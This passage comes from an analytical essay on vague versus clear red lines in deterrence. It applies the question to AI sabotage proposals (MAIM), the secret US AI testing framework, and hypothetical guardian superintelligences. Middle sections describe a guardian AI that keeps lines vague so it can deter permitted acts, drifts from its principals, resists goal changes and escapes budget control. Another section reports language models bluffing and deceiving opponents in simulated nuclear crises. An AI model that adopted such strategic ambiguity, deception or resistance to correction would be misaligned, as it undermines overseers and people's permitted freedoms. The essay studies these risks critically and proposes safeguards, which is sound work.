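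Other differences might instead make organisations respond less to vagueness than students do. A company can reduce its doubt by paying lawyers to estimate where the line is, and a government can do so by gathering intelligence about the enforcer and testing the line with small steps. A wrong guess also hurts a company's shareholders less if they have spread their money across many companies. But an official who would lose their job over a crossing may be much more cautious than the organisation would want. Because these effects work in opposite directions, a percentage from a student experiment can't serve as an estimate for a state or a firm.

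The direction of an effect may carry over to other settings better than its size. The reversal at high odds appeared among serious young offenders as well as students, so it probably isn't peculiar to undergraduates. The repeat drink-drivers studied by Midgette and colleagues faced real jail, and they also broke the less certain rule more often. But young offenders and repeat drink-drivers may be unusually willing to take risks, so they are poor stand-ins for a cautious foreign ministry.

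There is moderate evidence that an unclear consequence can deter more than a clear one, at least when people think they probably won't get caught and the possible penalty has no obvious upper limit. The evidence that an unclear demand deters more is much weaker. Feldman and Teichman's results suggest that people take doubt about a rule less seriously than doubt about its enforcement, and Montana's hard-to-judge limit led to more violations than a stricter, clearer one. Leaders in the missile crisis often chose to be clear about their demands even when they were vague about everything else.

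Vague lines could still deter many permitted acts when penalties are severe, but the main support for this is the model's arithmetic and accounts like Tang's of companies trying to guess what Beijing wants. In a direct test, researchers would tell some people that the line is at 0.7 and others only that it is somewhere between 0.4 and 1.0, offer both groups the same acts, and count how many acts below 0.7 each group gives up. None of the studies here did this. They mostly counted violations, which an enforcer wants to reduce anyway, rather than the permitted acts that people gave up.

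## Unclear red lines in current efforts to restrain AI development

Governments trying to restrain AI development already have to choose between clear and unclear red lines. Some researchers expect states to threaten to sabotage each other's most dangerous AI projects, but others doubt such threats can work without a clearer line. The American government reviews new AI models before release under rules it refuses to publish.

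### Threatening to sabotage a rival's AI

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* that no major power would let a rival build superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. The rival could use it to dominate other states, or could lose control of it and get everyone killed. They therefore expect states to sabotage any project that seems threatening, and the fear of sabotage to discourage such projects. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Unlike nuclear retaliation, which follows an attack, the sabotage would happen before the AI did any harm.

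The response could start with spying and covert sabotage, such as tampering with an AI's training. It could escalate to open cyberattacks on data centres or their power plants, then physical attacks on them, and finally wider hostilities. Hendrycks and colleagues want states to be clear about these steps, so that nobody mistakes a limited attack for the start of a war. They say less about what would trigger a response. A state should expect sabotage if any rival believes its project poses an unacceptable risk.

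Their main candidate for a red line is fully automated AI research, which they call an "intelligence recursion". They imagine an AI that does world-class research about 100 times as fast as a human. Its developer runs 10,000 copies, which design the next generation of AI without human help. Even if this sped up progress only tenfold, a decade of advances would take a year.

### Where fully automated research begins

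Research in which AIs help people is easy to tell apart from research in which people play no part, but developers can move from one to the other gradually. They might let AIs write more of the code, then choose the experiments, then approve the results. A state could use salami tactics here without ever taking a step that plainly justified an attack.

In *Refining MAIM* (2025), an essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, David Abecassis says the major problem with the proposal is that it lacks clear lines that rivals can monitor. He argues that a line at fully automated AI research comes too late, because a state might get from there to superintelligence before its rivals could respond. An earlier line, at models capable of such research, would be hard to place. A model that programs better will probably also be better at AI research, even if nobody designed it for that. Developers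 can't reliably predict how capable a model will be, and they can make it more capable after training, so a state could cross the line without meaning to.

Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that states could use the threat of sabotage to make rivals accept inspections. Abecassis finds this circular, because the threat requires a red line that the enforcer can monitor, and the enforcer can't monitor it until it has the inspections.

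Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, add that developers might hide their data centres or spread the work over many sites. Even if rivals could see a project, they might not be able to judge how dangerous it was. Jason Ross Arnold, in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), gives the example of the Chinese company DeepSeek, which surprised American officials in January 2025 with a model that had needed much less money and infrastructure than its American competitors. Spies who only counted chips could miss an advance like this. They could also raise a false alarm, for example if China stockpiled chips for a national cloud computing service and the United States mistook this for a bid for superintelligence.

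A vague line is more burdensome when the enforcer can't see projects clearly, because a cautious state then has to avoid harmless projects that look like forbidden ones, as well as projects that might cross the line. Arnold fears that states would respond less cautiously, since a state that expects a mistaken attack has a reason to attack first.

Abecassis would rather draw the line much earlier, at the manufacture of advanced chips or their concentration in large data centres. Rivals could monitor such a limit more easily, but it would openly forbid a lot of useful AI development, a drawback he accepts. South Dakota made a similar choice when it banned drink-drivers from drinking any alcohol. But if developers keep learning to do more with fewer chips, as DeepSeek did, states would have to keep tightening the limit.

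### Power grids, reasonable care and tax law

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that a huge fleet of AIs designing its successors would clearly justify sabotage. They cite projections that this process would take months to years to produce superintelligence, which would give rivals time to act. They also deny that deterrence needs a precise line, and use examples from cyber warfare and law to argue that ambiguity "can be an asset".

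American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, but they haven't said how destructive it would have to be. Hendrycks and Khoja point out that no cyberattack has taken down the American power grid. Fear of retaliation may well be part of the reason, since *Superintelligence Strategy* describes power grids as fragile and assumes that some states have the skill to attack them. But a nationwide blackout would cross any plausible line, so a precise threat would have covered it too. To show that the vagueness helped, Hendrycks and Khoja would need evidence that rivals also avoid smaller attacks, which the United States might have tolerated. A state at peace also has little to gain from blacking out a rival, but it might gain enormously from building superintelligence first.

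The example even counts against their proposal. Wildeford and Delaney note that the 2018 American nuclear policy allowed a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. China couldn't be sure that hacking an American data centre or its power supply would stay below this threshold. The vague threat that protects the grid could therefore also protect a dangerous AI project from sabotage.

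Hendrycks and Khoja's legal example is the word "reasonable", which constrains people even though laws often leave it undefined. But courts decide what was reasonable and explain their decisions, so people can learn from earlier cases. Under MAIM, the state that felt threatened would make that judgment itself, perhaps in secret. Calfee and Craswell also showed that an uncertain legal standard can make firms either too careful or not careful enough, so people may obey vague laws even if the vagueness doesn't make them more obedient.

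Hendrycks and Khoja also say that tax law is one of the only areas of law without such terms, and that it is particularly fragile. But the US tax code does use them, for example when it lets businesses deduct "ordinary and necessary" expenses, including "a reasonable allowance for salaries". Still, people do look for loopholes in precise tax rules, and they would do the same with an exact limit on AI chips. A developer could stay just below the limit and make up the difference with better methods.

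Hendrycks and Khoja defend some vagueness, but they agree that a threat to sabotage "AGI", or artificial general intelligence, would be too vague to influence anyone. They want rival states to keep talking until they understand each other's limits. Abecassis also wants clear lines, but disagrees with them about whether deterrence can work before states have those lines.

### When sabotage costs only the project

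In the earlier model, vagueness deters permitted acts only if the penalty is more than twice the gain, and MAIM may not meet that condition. Hendrycks and Khoja quote an objection by Iskander Rehman and colleagues at the RAND Corporation, a research institute, that a state loses about as much by halting its own project as by having it sabotaged.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that superintelligence would be worth 100 to a state and cost 20 to build. The state gains 80 if the project succeeds and loses 20 if rivals sabotage it. If the state knows that rivals will sabotage the project, it doesn't build. If it sees an even chance that the project is over the line and will be sabotaged, it gains 30 on average by building, so it builds. In this example, the state goes ahead under a vague line with a project it would have dropped under a clear one. At the same even odds, a vague line would deter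 projects that a clear line allows only if they cost more than half of what they were worth.

The real penalty might be smaller still, because sabotage can fail. Abecassis reports that in tabletop exercises, players representing the United States and China have often secretly sabotaged each other's AI projects. The sabotage slowed the projects, but he has yet to see it stop one.

A threat of war would reverse the result. If crossing the line also led to a war that added 300 to the state's losses, the penalty would be 400, or five times the gain. The state would then keep well away from a vague line and give up some projects that its rivals would have allowed. Abecassis thinks MAIM would probably need such a threat to work, and that the threat would make uncontrolled escalation much more likely. Vagueness therefore adds the most deterrence when MAIM includes a threat of war, which is also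 when it is most dangerous.

Whether states would carry out such threats is also uncertain. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) reports that researchers differ widely on how likely states are to attack a rival to stop its AI development, with Hendrycks and colleagues at the high end. The paper explores a different approach, in which the United States would try to convince its rivals that it wouldn't use powerful AI to threaten their survival.

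### The unpublished American testing rules

American AI developers already face an unclear line. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), an article in the legal publication Lawfare, explains that the government has not published its framework for reviewing advanced AI models. Outsiders therefore don't know which models the framework covers, who has access to it, or whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. The nonprofit Protect Democracy Project sued for the documents and reached an agreement with the government in September. But in November, The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that the government had still declined to produce the most important ones.

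The framework began with an executive order that President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, after Anthropic announced Mythos, an AI model with powerful hacking abilities. According to Reddy's *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI*, the order directed national security agencies to build a classified test of AI models' cyber capabilities and to design a voluntary process for developers to ask whether an unreleased model was covered. The order stated that it did not authorise mandatory licensing.

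Ten days later, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw Mythos and a related model, Fable. According to Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*, officials had no agreed threshold for when a model was too dangerous, and apparently acted because Amazon had reported a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards. Conner reports that the models returned on 1 July. An essay for Harvard Law Review argues that export law is a strained basis for the action, partly because the government had rescinded a rule that would have created a control category for the models' underlying data. Developers had learned that the government might take a model off the market, but they still didn't know what would prompt it to do so or whether the courts would allow it.

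On 4 August, officials showed the framework to companies including Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic. People briefed on the meetings told Axios that it covers closed-source models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, and excludes open models (*Scoop: Inside Trump's AI framework*, 2026). Publishing the text would tell smaller companies what the larger ones already know, but nobody could be sure where the line was because the framework does not clearly define "state-of-the-art". The companies in the meetings had a limited advantage, since Axios reported in September that they were essentially relying on memory.

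### Reasons for the secrecy

Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) summarises a letter of 30 October in which the government explained why it was withholding all 60 pages it had found, including the seven-page framework. The government said that disclosure could cause "grave damage to national security". It also cited the confidentiality of internal deliberations and a law on sharing cybersecurity information. Most of the other records name "trusted partners" that may use a model before its release. The government said it had derived these names from the AI companies' confidential customer lists.

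These reasons for secrecy are strongest for the tests. A developer that knew the questions could train a model to appear less capable, and a hostile government could learn which weaknesses worry American officials. The reasons are weaker for the rule about which models the government will test. Tech Policy Press suggests keeping the tests classified but publishing a threshold, based on computing power or capabilities, so that developers know whether they face a review.

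Critics object mainly to the power that secrecy gives the government. Writing for Protect Democracy, Allen (2026) complains in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* that officials now choose which companies can release their products, without oversight from Congress or the public. Gold (2026) reports in *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* that more than two dozen organisations from the left and right have asked the White House to publish the framework. In the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, Conner argues that a president could use such a system to favour political allies, but accepts that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same.

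Anthropic was already in a legal fight with the Defense Department, so Transformer found it hard to tell whether officials were worried about safety or wanted to hurt a company they disliked. Other developers have the same difficulty. If they can't tell which models are too dangerous, they may decide it is safest to stay on good terms with the administration.

The secrecy is clearly deliberate, because officials decided not to publish the framework and have kept to that decision despite a lawsuit. It is much less clear that they want developers to be unsure where the line is. Their letter doesn't mention making developers more cautious, although the documents they withheld might reveal such a motive. They may have left "state-of-the-art" undefined simply because the best models change every few months and the order gave them only 60 days to write the framework.

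### What developers did

OpenAI changed its plans soon after the action against Anthropic. On 26 June, it released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, whose names it had shared with the government. Sam Altman, the chief executive, called the limited release "bad news" and said the government had asked for it. By 8 July, the government had approved a broad release. In his Center for American Progress article, Conner calls the export controls an implicit threat to every developer. The timing makes it plausible that OpenAI had these controls in mind when it limited the release.

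But OpenAI was answering a direct request, not guessing where a line might be, and officials didn't finish the framework until five weeks later. The episode suggests that a developer will cooperate with a government that has just punished a competitor. It provides little evidence about whether an unclear line makes developers more cautious than a clear one would.

The government's list of withheld records includes 28 emails and letters, sent to AI companies between 25 June and 17 September, that name partners cleared for early access to a covered model. Some developers were therefore taking part before the framework was complete, but the list doesn't show why.

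Vagueness could draw more companies into the process. A developer that can't tell whether its model is covered has a reason to ask, and it may postpone the release while it waits for an answer. If the model isn't covered, the unclear line has delayed a permitted release. But vagueness could also keep companies away. Semafor reported industry fears that companies outside the August meetings would not volunteer for a review because they knew too little about what they would be agreeing to. To find out which effect is stronger, researchers would need to know how many developers asked about models that weren't covered and how long they held those models back.

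## Whether an AI charged with preventing catastrophe would prefer unclear lines

Officials who keep a rule unclear often have several motives, and outsiders can only guess which one matters. An AI charged with preventing catastrophe would have a single task, so its reasons for keeping a rule unclear are easier to work out in advance. Nobody has built one, but a few writers have described what it would do and how people might limit it.

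### Proposals for a guardian AI

In *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?* (2011), the AI researcher Goertzel proposes a system somewhat more intelligent than people, connected to worldwide surveillance and in control of a huge number of robots. It would hold back dangerous technologies while people worked out how to create far more intelligent machines safely, and would hand control of the world to a more intelligent AI within 200 years. Goertzel compares it to a nanny who looks after children until they grow up. His follow-up article, *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity* (2012), also considers a version that would hold back far more intelligent machines permanently.

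The Nanny would have strong inhibitions against changing its goals, raising its own intelligence quickly, or doing anything whose result a large majority of people would oppose if they knew about it beforehand. It would also have to listen to thoughtful people who believed it was misinterpreting its goals, though Goertzel admits that it might misinterpret this instruction too. He replies only "Oops" to the objection that somebody might discover a fatal flaw once the Nanny was running, when it would be too late to undo the mistake.

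Besides guarding against catastrophe, the Nanny would help to end disease, involuntary death and scarcity. It would also prevent any technology that threatened its ability to pursue its goals. A company developing new computers or robots couldn't easily tell whether this applied to its work.

*A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future* describes an AI closer to a pure guardian. ASI stands for artificial superintelligence, and a night-watchman state is a government that does little more than protect people from violence and theft. The night watchman would prevent invasions, genocides, large-scale bioterrorism and the creation of rival superintelligences it couldn't trust, but it would leave ordinary murders to national governments. The major powers would agree on its duties before anyone built it, and they could later change those duties or retire it, though probably only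 by consensus.

Some of the night watchman's other duties would be harder to define. It would stop countries from claiming parts of space too early, and from using extortion and other underhanded tactics in negotiations. An invasion is easy to recognise, but governments will disagree about when hard bargaining becomes extortion. A panel of people or AIs could settle unclear cases, much as courts do. Alternatively, the night watchman could simulate such a panel, or work out what bargain the world's powers would reach. It would then be interpreting its own limits, perhaps only after somebody had acted.

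Both proposals depend on developers being able to make a superhuman AI follow its instructions. *Nanny AI*, a short reference entry, reports Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon's objection that a safe Nanny would require solving most of the problems of building an AI that is reliably good for humanity. But even an AI that followed its mandate perfectly might have a reason to keep its red lines vague if the mandate left something out.

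### An objective that counts only catastrophes

Neither Goertzel nor *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future* discusses vagueness as a strategy. The argument that a guardian would prefer vague lines is an inference from what the guardian tries to maximise or minimise.

In the earlier model, the true line is at 0.7 and everything below it is permitted, though not necessarily harmless. Principals might allow laboratories to study a dangerous virus, an act rated 0.6, because the likely medical benefit outweighs a tiny chance of a leak. If the guardian's objective counts only catastrophes, it includes the chance of a leak but not the medical benefit, so the guardian gains and loses nothing whenever a laboratory gives up such work.

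The guardian's mandate forbids it to announce a stricter line or punish an act at 0.6, but it can stay silent about where the line is unless the mandate also requires it to explain. When the penalty is severe, each increase in doubt about the line removes a few more small dangers, and the objective gives the guardian no reason to stop increasing it.

The result is different if the objective also values what people do. Call the expected harm of an act *h*, meaning the chance that it causes a catastrophe multiplied by the damage. Call the act's value to people *v*, and let *w* be the weight that the guardian's objective gives to this value. The guardian gains from deterring an act only if

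*h* > *w* × *v*.

The principals have a weight of 1, so they draw the line where *h* equals *v*. A guardian with a smaller weight would want people to stop sooner.

In this invented example, every act is worth 1. An act at the line has an expected harm of 1, and that harm halves with each step of 0.1 down the scale. The table shows where the guardian would like people to stop, and how much doubt on each side of the true line would make them stop there if the penalty were ten times the gain.

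| Weight on people's acts | Guardian wants people to stop at | Doubt needed on each side |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70 | none |
| 1/2 | 0.60 | 0.125 |
| 1/4 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 0 | as low as possible | as much as possible |

An AI guardian that valued people's acts half as much as its principals do would prefer to deter a seventh of the acts those principals allow. The principals might not notice the error, because the guardian would never break a rule.

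Goertzel's Nanny would have some reason for restraint, because it is supposed to help end disease and would lose useful medical research. But it might plan to do that research itself, and it would have no similar reason to protect amateur science or private space travel.

### Leaving only the lower edge unclear

Even a guardian that cares only about catastrophes might not want a line that is vague in both directions. Under the earlier vague line, with a penalty of 10, ordinary people, who gained 1 from each act, stopped at 0.46, but highly motivated people, who gained 8, continued past 0.7 to 0.88.

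If the expected harm keeps doubling above the line, each highly motivated person adds about three times as much danger as each ordinary person removes. Vagueness then reduces the total danger only if ordinary people outnumber highly motivated people by more than about three to one.

The guardian could avoid this trade-off by confirming that everything above 0.7 is forbidden and saying nothing about the rest. People might then think the line is somewhere between 0.4 and 0.7. Nobody would knowingly cross 0.7, because the penalty is larger than anyone's gain. Ordinary people would stop at 0.43, and highly motivated people at 0.64. The penalty would no longer have to be twice the gain, because people could only mistake the line for being stricter than it is.

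NATO's position on invasions and cyber attacks is similarly vague, and so is the fine of "at least $3" in the card experiment. A guardian would find this kind of vagueness the most useful, and everything it said would be true.

### Moving the line without amending the mandate

Political scientists use the term bureaucratic drift for an agency's policy moving away from what the legislature wanted while the statute stays the same. McNollgast, in *The Political Economy of Law*, offers a simple way to describe what a vague guardian would do. (McNollgast is the joint pen name of three American scholars.) Each person believes that the law is

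*L*₀ + *u*,

where *L*₀ is the law as society generally understands it and *u* is that person's own uncertainty about it. Interpreting the law makes *u* smaller, and changing the law moves *L*₀.

A vague guardian leaves the law at 0.7 and lets the uncertainty stay large. For people who face a severe penalty, the effect is much the same as if the principals had adopted a stricter law, although nobody has proposed or voted on one. Agencies usually drift from what their principals want by doing something others can challenge, such as issuing a rule or bringing a case, whereas this guardian could drift just by staying silent.

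A process for resolving disputes might not correct the drift. *Structural reform litigation* (2006) models lawsuits in which interest groups sue a government agency on behalf of the people it serves. Because courts let the two sides negotiate the remedy, the agency can end up further from its mandate even if the court has no policy preference. Similarly, a guardian and a nervous company might settle an unclear point by agreeing on a stricter line than the principals chose, and a neutral panel might approve it because neither side objected.

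But agencies do not always drift from what their overseers want. Weingast and Moran found in *The Myth of Runaway Bureaucracy* that the US Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition and consumer law, had chosen cases in line with the views of the Senate subcommittee that oversaw it, although critics in the 1970s called it a runaway agency. The agency and the subcommittee clashed in 1979 because the subcommittee had changed. Only two of its six members in 1977 had served on it the year before, and the new members were much less keen on consumer activism. Congress had kept control quietly, through budgets, appointments and the threat of hearings.

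The principals of a guardian AI would have fewer ways to correct or discipline it. Goertzel's Nanny would resist changes to its goals. The night watchman's duties would change only by consensus, so a single major power that liked the extra caution could block a correction. The night-watchman proposal would also let the guardian take part in the world economy to pay for improving itself. If it earned its own money this way, its principals couldn't discipline it by cutting its budget.

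### Counting only open interventions

Principals who fear an overbearing guardian might limit how often it may intervene, or treat few interventions as a sign of restraint, but this could make the problem worse. Weingast and Moran point out that the more effective Congress's "club behind the door" is, the less often Congress has to use it. Few hearings could therefore mean either that Congress has no control over an agency or that its control is nearly complete.

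Suppose people want to do 1,000 acts a year, spread evenly over the danger scale. They sometimes misjudge an act's danger by up to 0.05 in either direction, and they don't allow for these errors. If the line is clear, about 700 acts go ahead, and the guardian intervenes in the around a dozen that accidentally cross it. If the line is vague and people stop at 0.46, only 460 acts go ahead and none comes close to 0.7. The guardian never intervenes, so its record looks perfect, but people have given up about 240 permitted acts.

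A limit on interventions would give an AI guardian a reason to prefer slightly vague lines, even if it valued permitted acts exactly as its principals do. Vagueness would help it avoid some interventions, leaving more of its allowance for emergencies.

The Nanny's inhibition against unpopular actions is a better safeguard because it depends on what people would think of the result. It still has a gap, since staying silent may not count as an action and people are unlikely to protest a ban that nobody has issued.

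### Blocking instead of punishing

The argument so far assumes that the guardian punishes people, but it might just stop them. If the night watchman saw Russia preparing to invade Poland, it would tell Russia that the invasion would fail because the night watchman was far more powerful. If Russia continued, it would destroy Russia's weapons without hurting anyone.

As with the sabotage of AI projects, someone whose attempt fails then loses only what they spent on it. If people are unsure where the line is but their estimates centre on its true position, their doubt deters permitted acts only if an attempt costs more than half of what success is worth.

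For example, suppose the prize is 100 and the line could be anywhere from 0.4 to 1.0. If an attempt costs 10, people try everything up to 0.94, and the guardian has to block every attempt above 0.7. With a clear line, nobody would make those attempts, because they would certainly fail. A guardian that sometimes fails to block an attempt would therefore prefer a clear line. If an attempt costs 80, people stop at 0.52, and vagueness again deters many permitted acts.

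A blocking guardian would thus gain most from vagueness about slow, expensive projects, such as a new vaccine plant or a large AI training run. But if it warned people before they had spent much, a failed attempt would cost them little and they would have no reason to stay far below the line. A guardian that wanted to deter them would therefore wait until they had spent more before intervening.

Blocking can also include a penalty. A country that loses its tanks in a failed invasion is much weaker afterwards, even if nobody dies.

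### Surveillance as a substitute for fear

*Narrow AI Nanny* suggests a simpler system than Goertzel's, a kind of AI police that would monitor the whole world, predict what people were going to do and stop them. If it worked perfectly, it would stop every deliberate attack, so making people afraid would not prevent any more.

Even an AI that saw everything could fail to prevent an accident. A virus could escape from a permitted experiment before the AI had time to react, so the risk would be slightly lower if the laboratory never did the experiment. If the AI's objective counted only catastrophes, it would still prefer the laboratory to be unsure whether the experiment was allowed, because the laboratory might then avoid it.

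Most people also wouldn't want a guardian that watched everything. The night watchman is supposed to intrude as little as possible. *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future* expects this to be easy when preventing invasions and a little harder when preventing bioterrorism. But the less a guardian can see, the more it depends on deterrence, so by protecting people's privacy, the principals would give it a stronger reason to keep its lines vague.

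### Probing, hiding and revolt

Vagueness could also make catastrophes more likely. People who don't know where the line is may probe it and, as in the earlier example, find it only by crossing it. A speeding driver who does this gets a fine, but someone testing the limits of virus research could start a pandemic.

People might also hide permitted work for fear that the guardian would misjudge it. Suppose only ten laboratories work in secret, all doing forbidden research. Any secret laboratory the guardian finds is then a dangerous one. If 90 harmless laboratories also go into hiding, nine out of ten discoveries will be false alarms.

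The night watchman would need the support of the major powers, and a government that expected unclear rules could refuse to take part, build its own superintelligence or attack the project. This threat would be strongest before the night watchman existed. Once it was by far the most capable AI, a revolt would probably fail, and governments could remove it only through the procedure they had agreed on.

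A guardian that cared only about catastrophes might make its lines clear because of these dangers. But it would only be weighing one danger against another, so if people quietly accepted the vagueness and gave up more of what they were allowed to do, it would have no reason to clarify the lines.

### Honesty and impartiality

If developers trained a guardian to be honest as well as safe, it would not lie about its line, so it couldn't tell someone that a permitted act at 0.6 was forbidden. But it could decline to answer, and many people would take this as a warning. Honesty would rule out strategic silence only if it included a duty to correct misunderstandings the guardian noticed.

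Sometimes the guardian might not know where the line should be, because nobody can say exactly how dangerous a new technology is before people have studied it. This isn't strategic ambiguity, but a guardian that benefits from doubt has less reason to find the answer, or to tell people once it has.

A comment published with *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future* suggests that an impartial judge who was hard to sway would allow "more fuzzy rules". This is partly true, because one reason people fear vague rules is that officials might use them against their enemies. American AI developers worried about this after the government forced Anthropic to withdraw its models. But a guardian that treated every country equally could still give too little weight to everyone's freedom.

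### Which human motives would remain

Some of the reasons governments are vague would largely disappear for the night watchman. Presidents want to be free to abandon a threat because carrying it out could mean a war. The night watchman could stop an invasion with little harm to itself, so it would seldom need to abandon a threat. It also wouldn't need to hide weakness if it were much stronger than everyone else, though it might do so in its early years, or where it couldn't see well enough to catch bioterrorists.

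The AI would also have less use for dual deterrence. With good surveillance, it could probably tell who had provoked whom, so a clear promise to stop only unprovoked attacks would restrain both sides.

The powers that set an AI guardian's rules might still leave its red lines vague as a compromise among themselves. *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future* suggests that China might support the project only if the rules made an explicit exception for an invasion of Taiwan. If the powers couldn't agree on that exception, they might leave the wording vague, as the NATO allies did with their promise of mutual defence. The guardian would then have an unclear line that it hadn't chosen.

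A desire for influence is harder to rule out. Goertzel argues that "power corrupts" describes human psychology, and that an AI designed to pursue certain goals has no automatic reason to become greedy. He also thinks the AI researcher Steve Omohundro's argument that any AI would seek resources and power applies only to AIs competing with others of similar strength. But even if Goertzel is right about both, a guardian could gain influence that it didn't seek and nobody gave it, by deterring small dangers.

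An AI guardian's most likely motive for keeping red lines vague is to deter acts that fall short of them. Most enforcers have no reason to deter harmless acts, but a guardian whose objective ignored the value of permitted acts would regard very few permitted acts as harmless.

### Simulated nuclear crises

No experiment has put an AI in the role of a guardian, but researchers have studied how language models make threats. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear states in 21 games. Newer models have since replaced all three. Each turn, a model announced what it intended to do and privately chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

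Gemini described being unpredictable as a strategy in 29 percent of its turns, Claude in 14 percent, and GPT-5.2 never. This didn't obviously help Gemini, which won a third of its games and did what it had announced only half the time. Its opponents rated it not credible more than twice as often as they did the other two models.

Claude, which won two-thirds of its games, used uncertainty more selectively. When tension was low, it did what it had announced 84 percent of the time. When tension was higher, most of its actions were more aggressive than its announcements. Payne concludes that these announcements worked as minimum bounds, which makes them similar to the fine of "at least $3". But the advantage was not reliable. Against the other models, Claude won all six of its games without a deadline but only two of the six with one.

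The models also made 285 explicit threats of the form "if you do this, I will do that". The opponent de-escalated in the next turn after 77 of them, or 27 percent. GPT-5.2 made 241 of the threats, including one that promised only "appropriate measures", and often failed to act on them. Claude made 34 and followed through more consistently, yet opponents de-escalated after 29 percent of its threats, almost the same as the 27 percent for GPT-5.2. Payne did not sort the threats by how clear they were, so these figures don't show whether vague ones worked better.

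The design of the game probably affected the results too. A state gained territory by acting more aggressively than its rival, which gave both players a reason to ignore threats. The instructions also described one leader as unpredictable and inclined to keep adversaries guessing, so a model that behaved this way may have been following them.

The games show that models will mislead an opponent when the rules allow it. Payne notes that developers commonly train models to be honest as well as helpful and harmless, and this training evidently didn't prevent bluffing in a game. But a model that deceives a rival in a fictional war might still be open with people it is supposed to protect. The players were fighting for territory, and none of them had a mandate, a fixed line to publish or keep secret, or a population it might deter from permitted acts.

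## Duties of clarity that a mandate could impose

Police and prosecutors can also gain influence from vague rules, and courts have found ways to limit this. Principals could draw on the courts' reasoning to write duties of clarity into a guardian AI's mandate.

### How courts treat vague laws

Under the American void-for-vagueness doctrine, judges refuse to enforce a law that is too unclear. In *Johnson v. United States* (2015), the U.S. Supreme Court explained that a vague criminal law may fail to give ordinary people "fair notice of the conduct it punishes" or be "so standardless that it invites arbitrary enforcement".

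In *Johnson v. United States* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down a clause in a law that increased the punishment for people with several violent felonies on their record. The clause counted any crime that posed "a serious potential risk of physical injury to another". Johnson had received a 15-year sentence after the lower courts counted his earlier conviction for possessing a short-barrelled shotgun. The Court struck the clause down because judges had to guess how risky a typical case of each crime was, and then how much risk was too much. In *Sessions v. Dimaya* (2018), it struck down a similar clause that the government was using to try to deport a legal resident with two burglary convictions.

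A mandate to stop "any act that poses a serious risk of catastrophe" would have a similar weakness. The Court did accept laws that apply a standard such as "substantial risk" to what someone actually did, and a guardian would also be judging real projects. But people planning those projects would still have to guess how much risk the guardian would tolerate.

A law can be clear enough without being exact. In *Grayned v. City of Rockford* (1972), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld a city's ban on wilfully making noise that disturbs a school while classes are in session. The Court accepted that the police would need some judgment, because they had to show that the noise had interfered with school activities and couldn't arrest people just for being "annoying". In *Papachristou et al. v. City of Jacksonville* (1972), the Court struck down Jacksonville's vagrancy law because it made normally innocent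 activities criminal and gave the police "almost unfettered discretion".

American judges have also noticed that vague laws deter permitted acts. A U.S. Supreme Court (1974) opinion repeats the warning in *Grayned* that uncertain meanings lead people to "steer far wider of the unlawful zone" than they would if the boundaries were clear. The First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Grayned v. City of Rockford* lists this as a third evil of vague laws, but only where they inhibit First Amendment freedoms such as speech. A guardian could deter permitted acts of any kind, even if it were impartial.

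The rule of lenity requires judges to choose the reading that favours the defendant when a criminal law has two plausible meanings. In *McBoyle v. United States* (1931), the Supreme Court overturned the conviction of a man who had transported a stolen aeroplane, because the law covered stolen "vehicles" and most people would take that to mean land vehicles. Courts usually apply lenity only after other ways of interpreting a law have failed, which limits the protection it gives defendants.

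The legal philosopher Lon Fuller argued in *The Morality of Law* (1964) that a ruler who keeps rules secret or unintelligible has failed to make law at all. Fuller imagined a king, Rex, who writes a legal code, declares it a state secret and promises to follow it when he judges his subjects. Even if he applies the code consistently, they can't use it to decide what to do. When he later publishes a code, nobody can understand it. Fuller's eight requirements for law include that rules be public, clear and in force before the acts they govern, and that officials follow them as written. A guardian that judged every act by the same line but never revealed it would repeat Rex's mistake of keeping the code secret.

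### Five duties for a guardian AI

Principals could adapt these ideas into a mandate such as this:

1. The guardian may act against someone only for crossing a line that had been public for at least 30 days, in words that an ordinary reader can apply.
2. Any act that no published line clearly forbids is permitted. The guardian may not punish it, obstruct it or hint that it might.
3. If the guardian has good reason to think that people are avoiding a permitted act for fear of it, it must promptly tell them that the act is permitted. If it sees someone preparing a forbidden act, it must warn them at once.
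4. Anyone may ask whether a planned act crosses a line. The guardian must answer within 14 days, state how sure it is and say what evidence would change its answer.
5. Only the principals may write, amend or withdraw a line. The guardian may propose changes, but only in public and with reasons.

The duty to publish stops the guardian from inventing a rule after the event, but it would achieve little if the guardian could publish a line against "endangering humanity" and decide later what that meant. The principals therefore also need a test of clarity. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) offers one for the Model Spec, the company's public description of how its models should behave. OpenAI wants the rules to be specific enough that one reader can apply them to a realistic case and another will recognise the answer as clearly inside or outside the lines. Under a similar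 test, a guardian's line wouldn't count as published if independent readers often disagreed about such cases.

A mandate could require the guardian to treat everything it has not declared forbidden as permitted. This would stop the guardian from confirming only that the worst acts are forbidden and leaving people to worry about the rest, because people could take its silence as permission.

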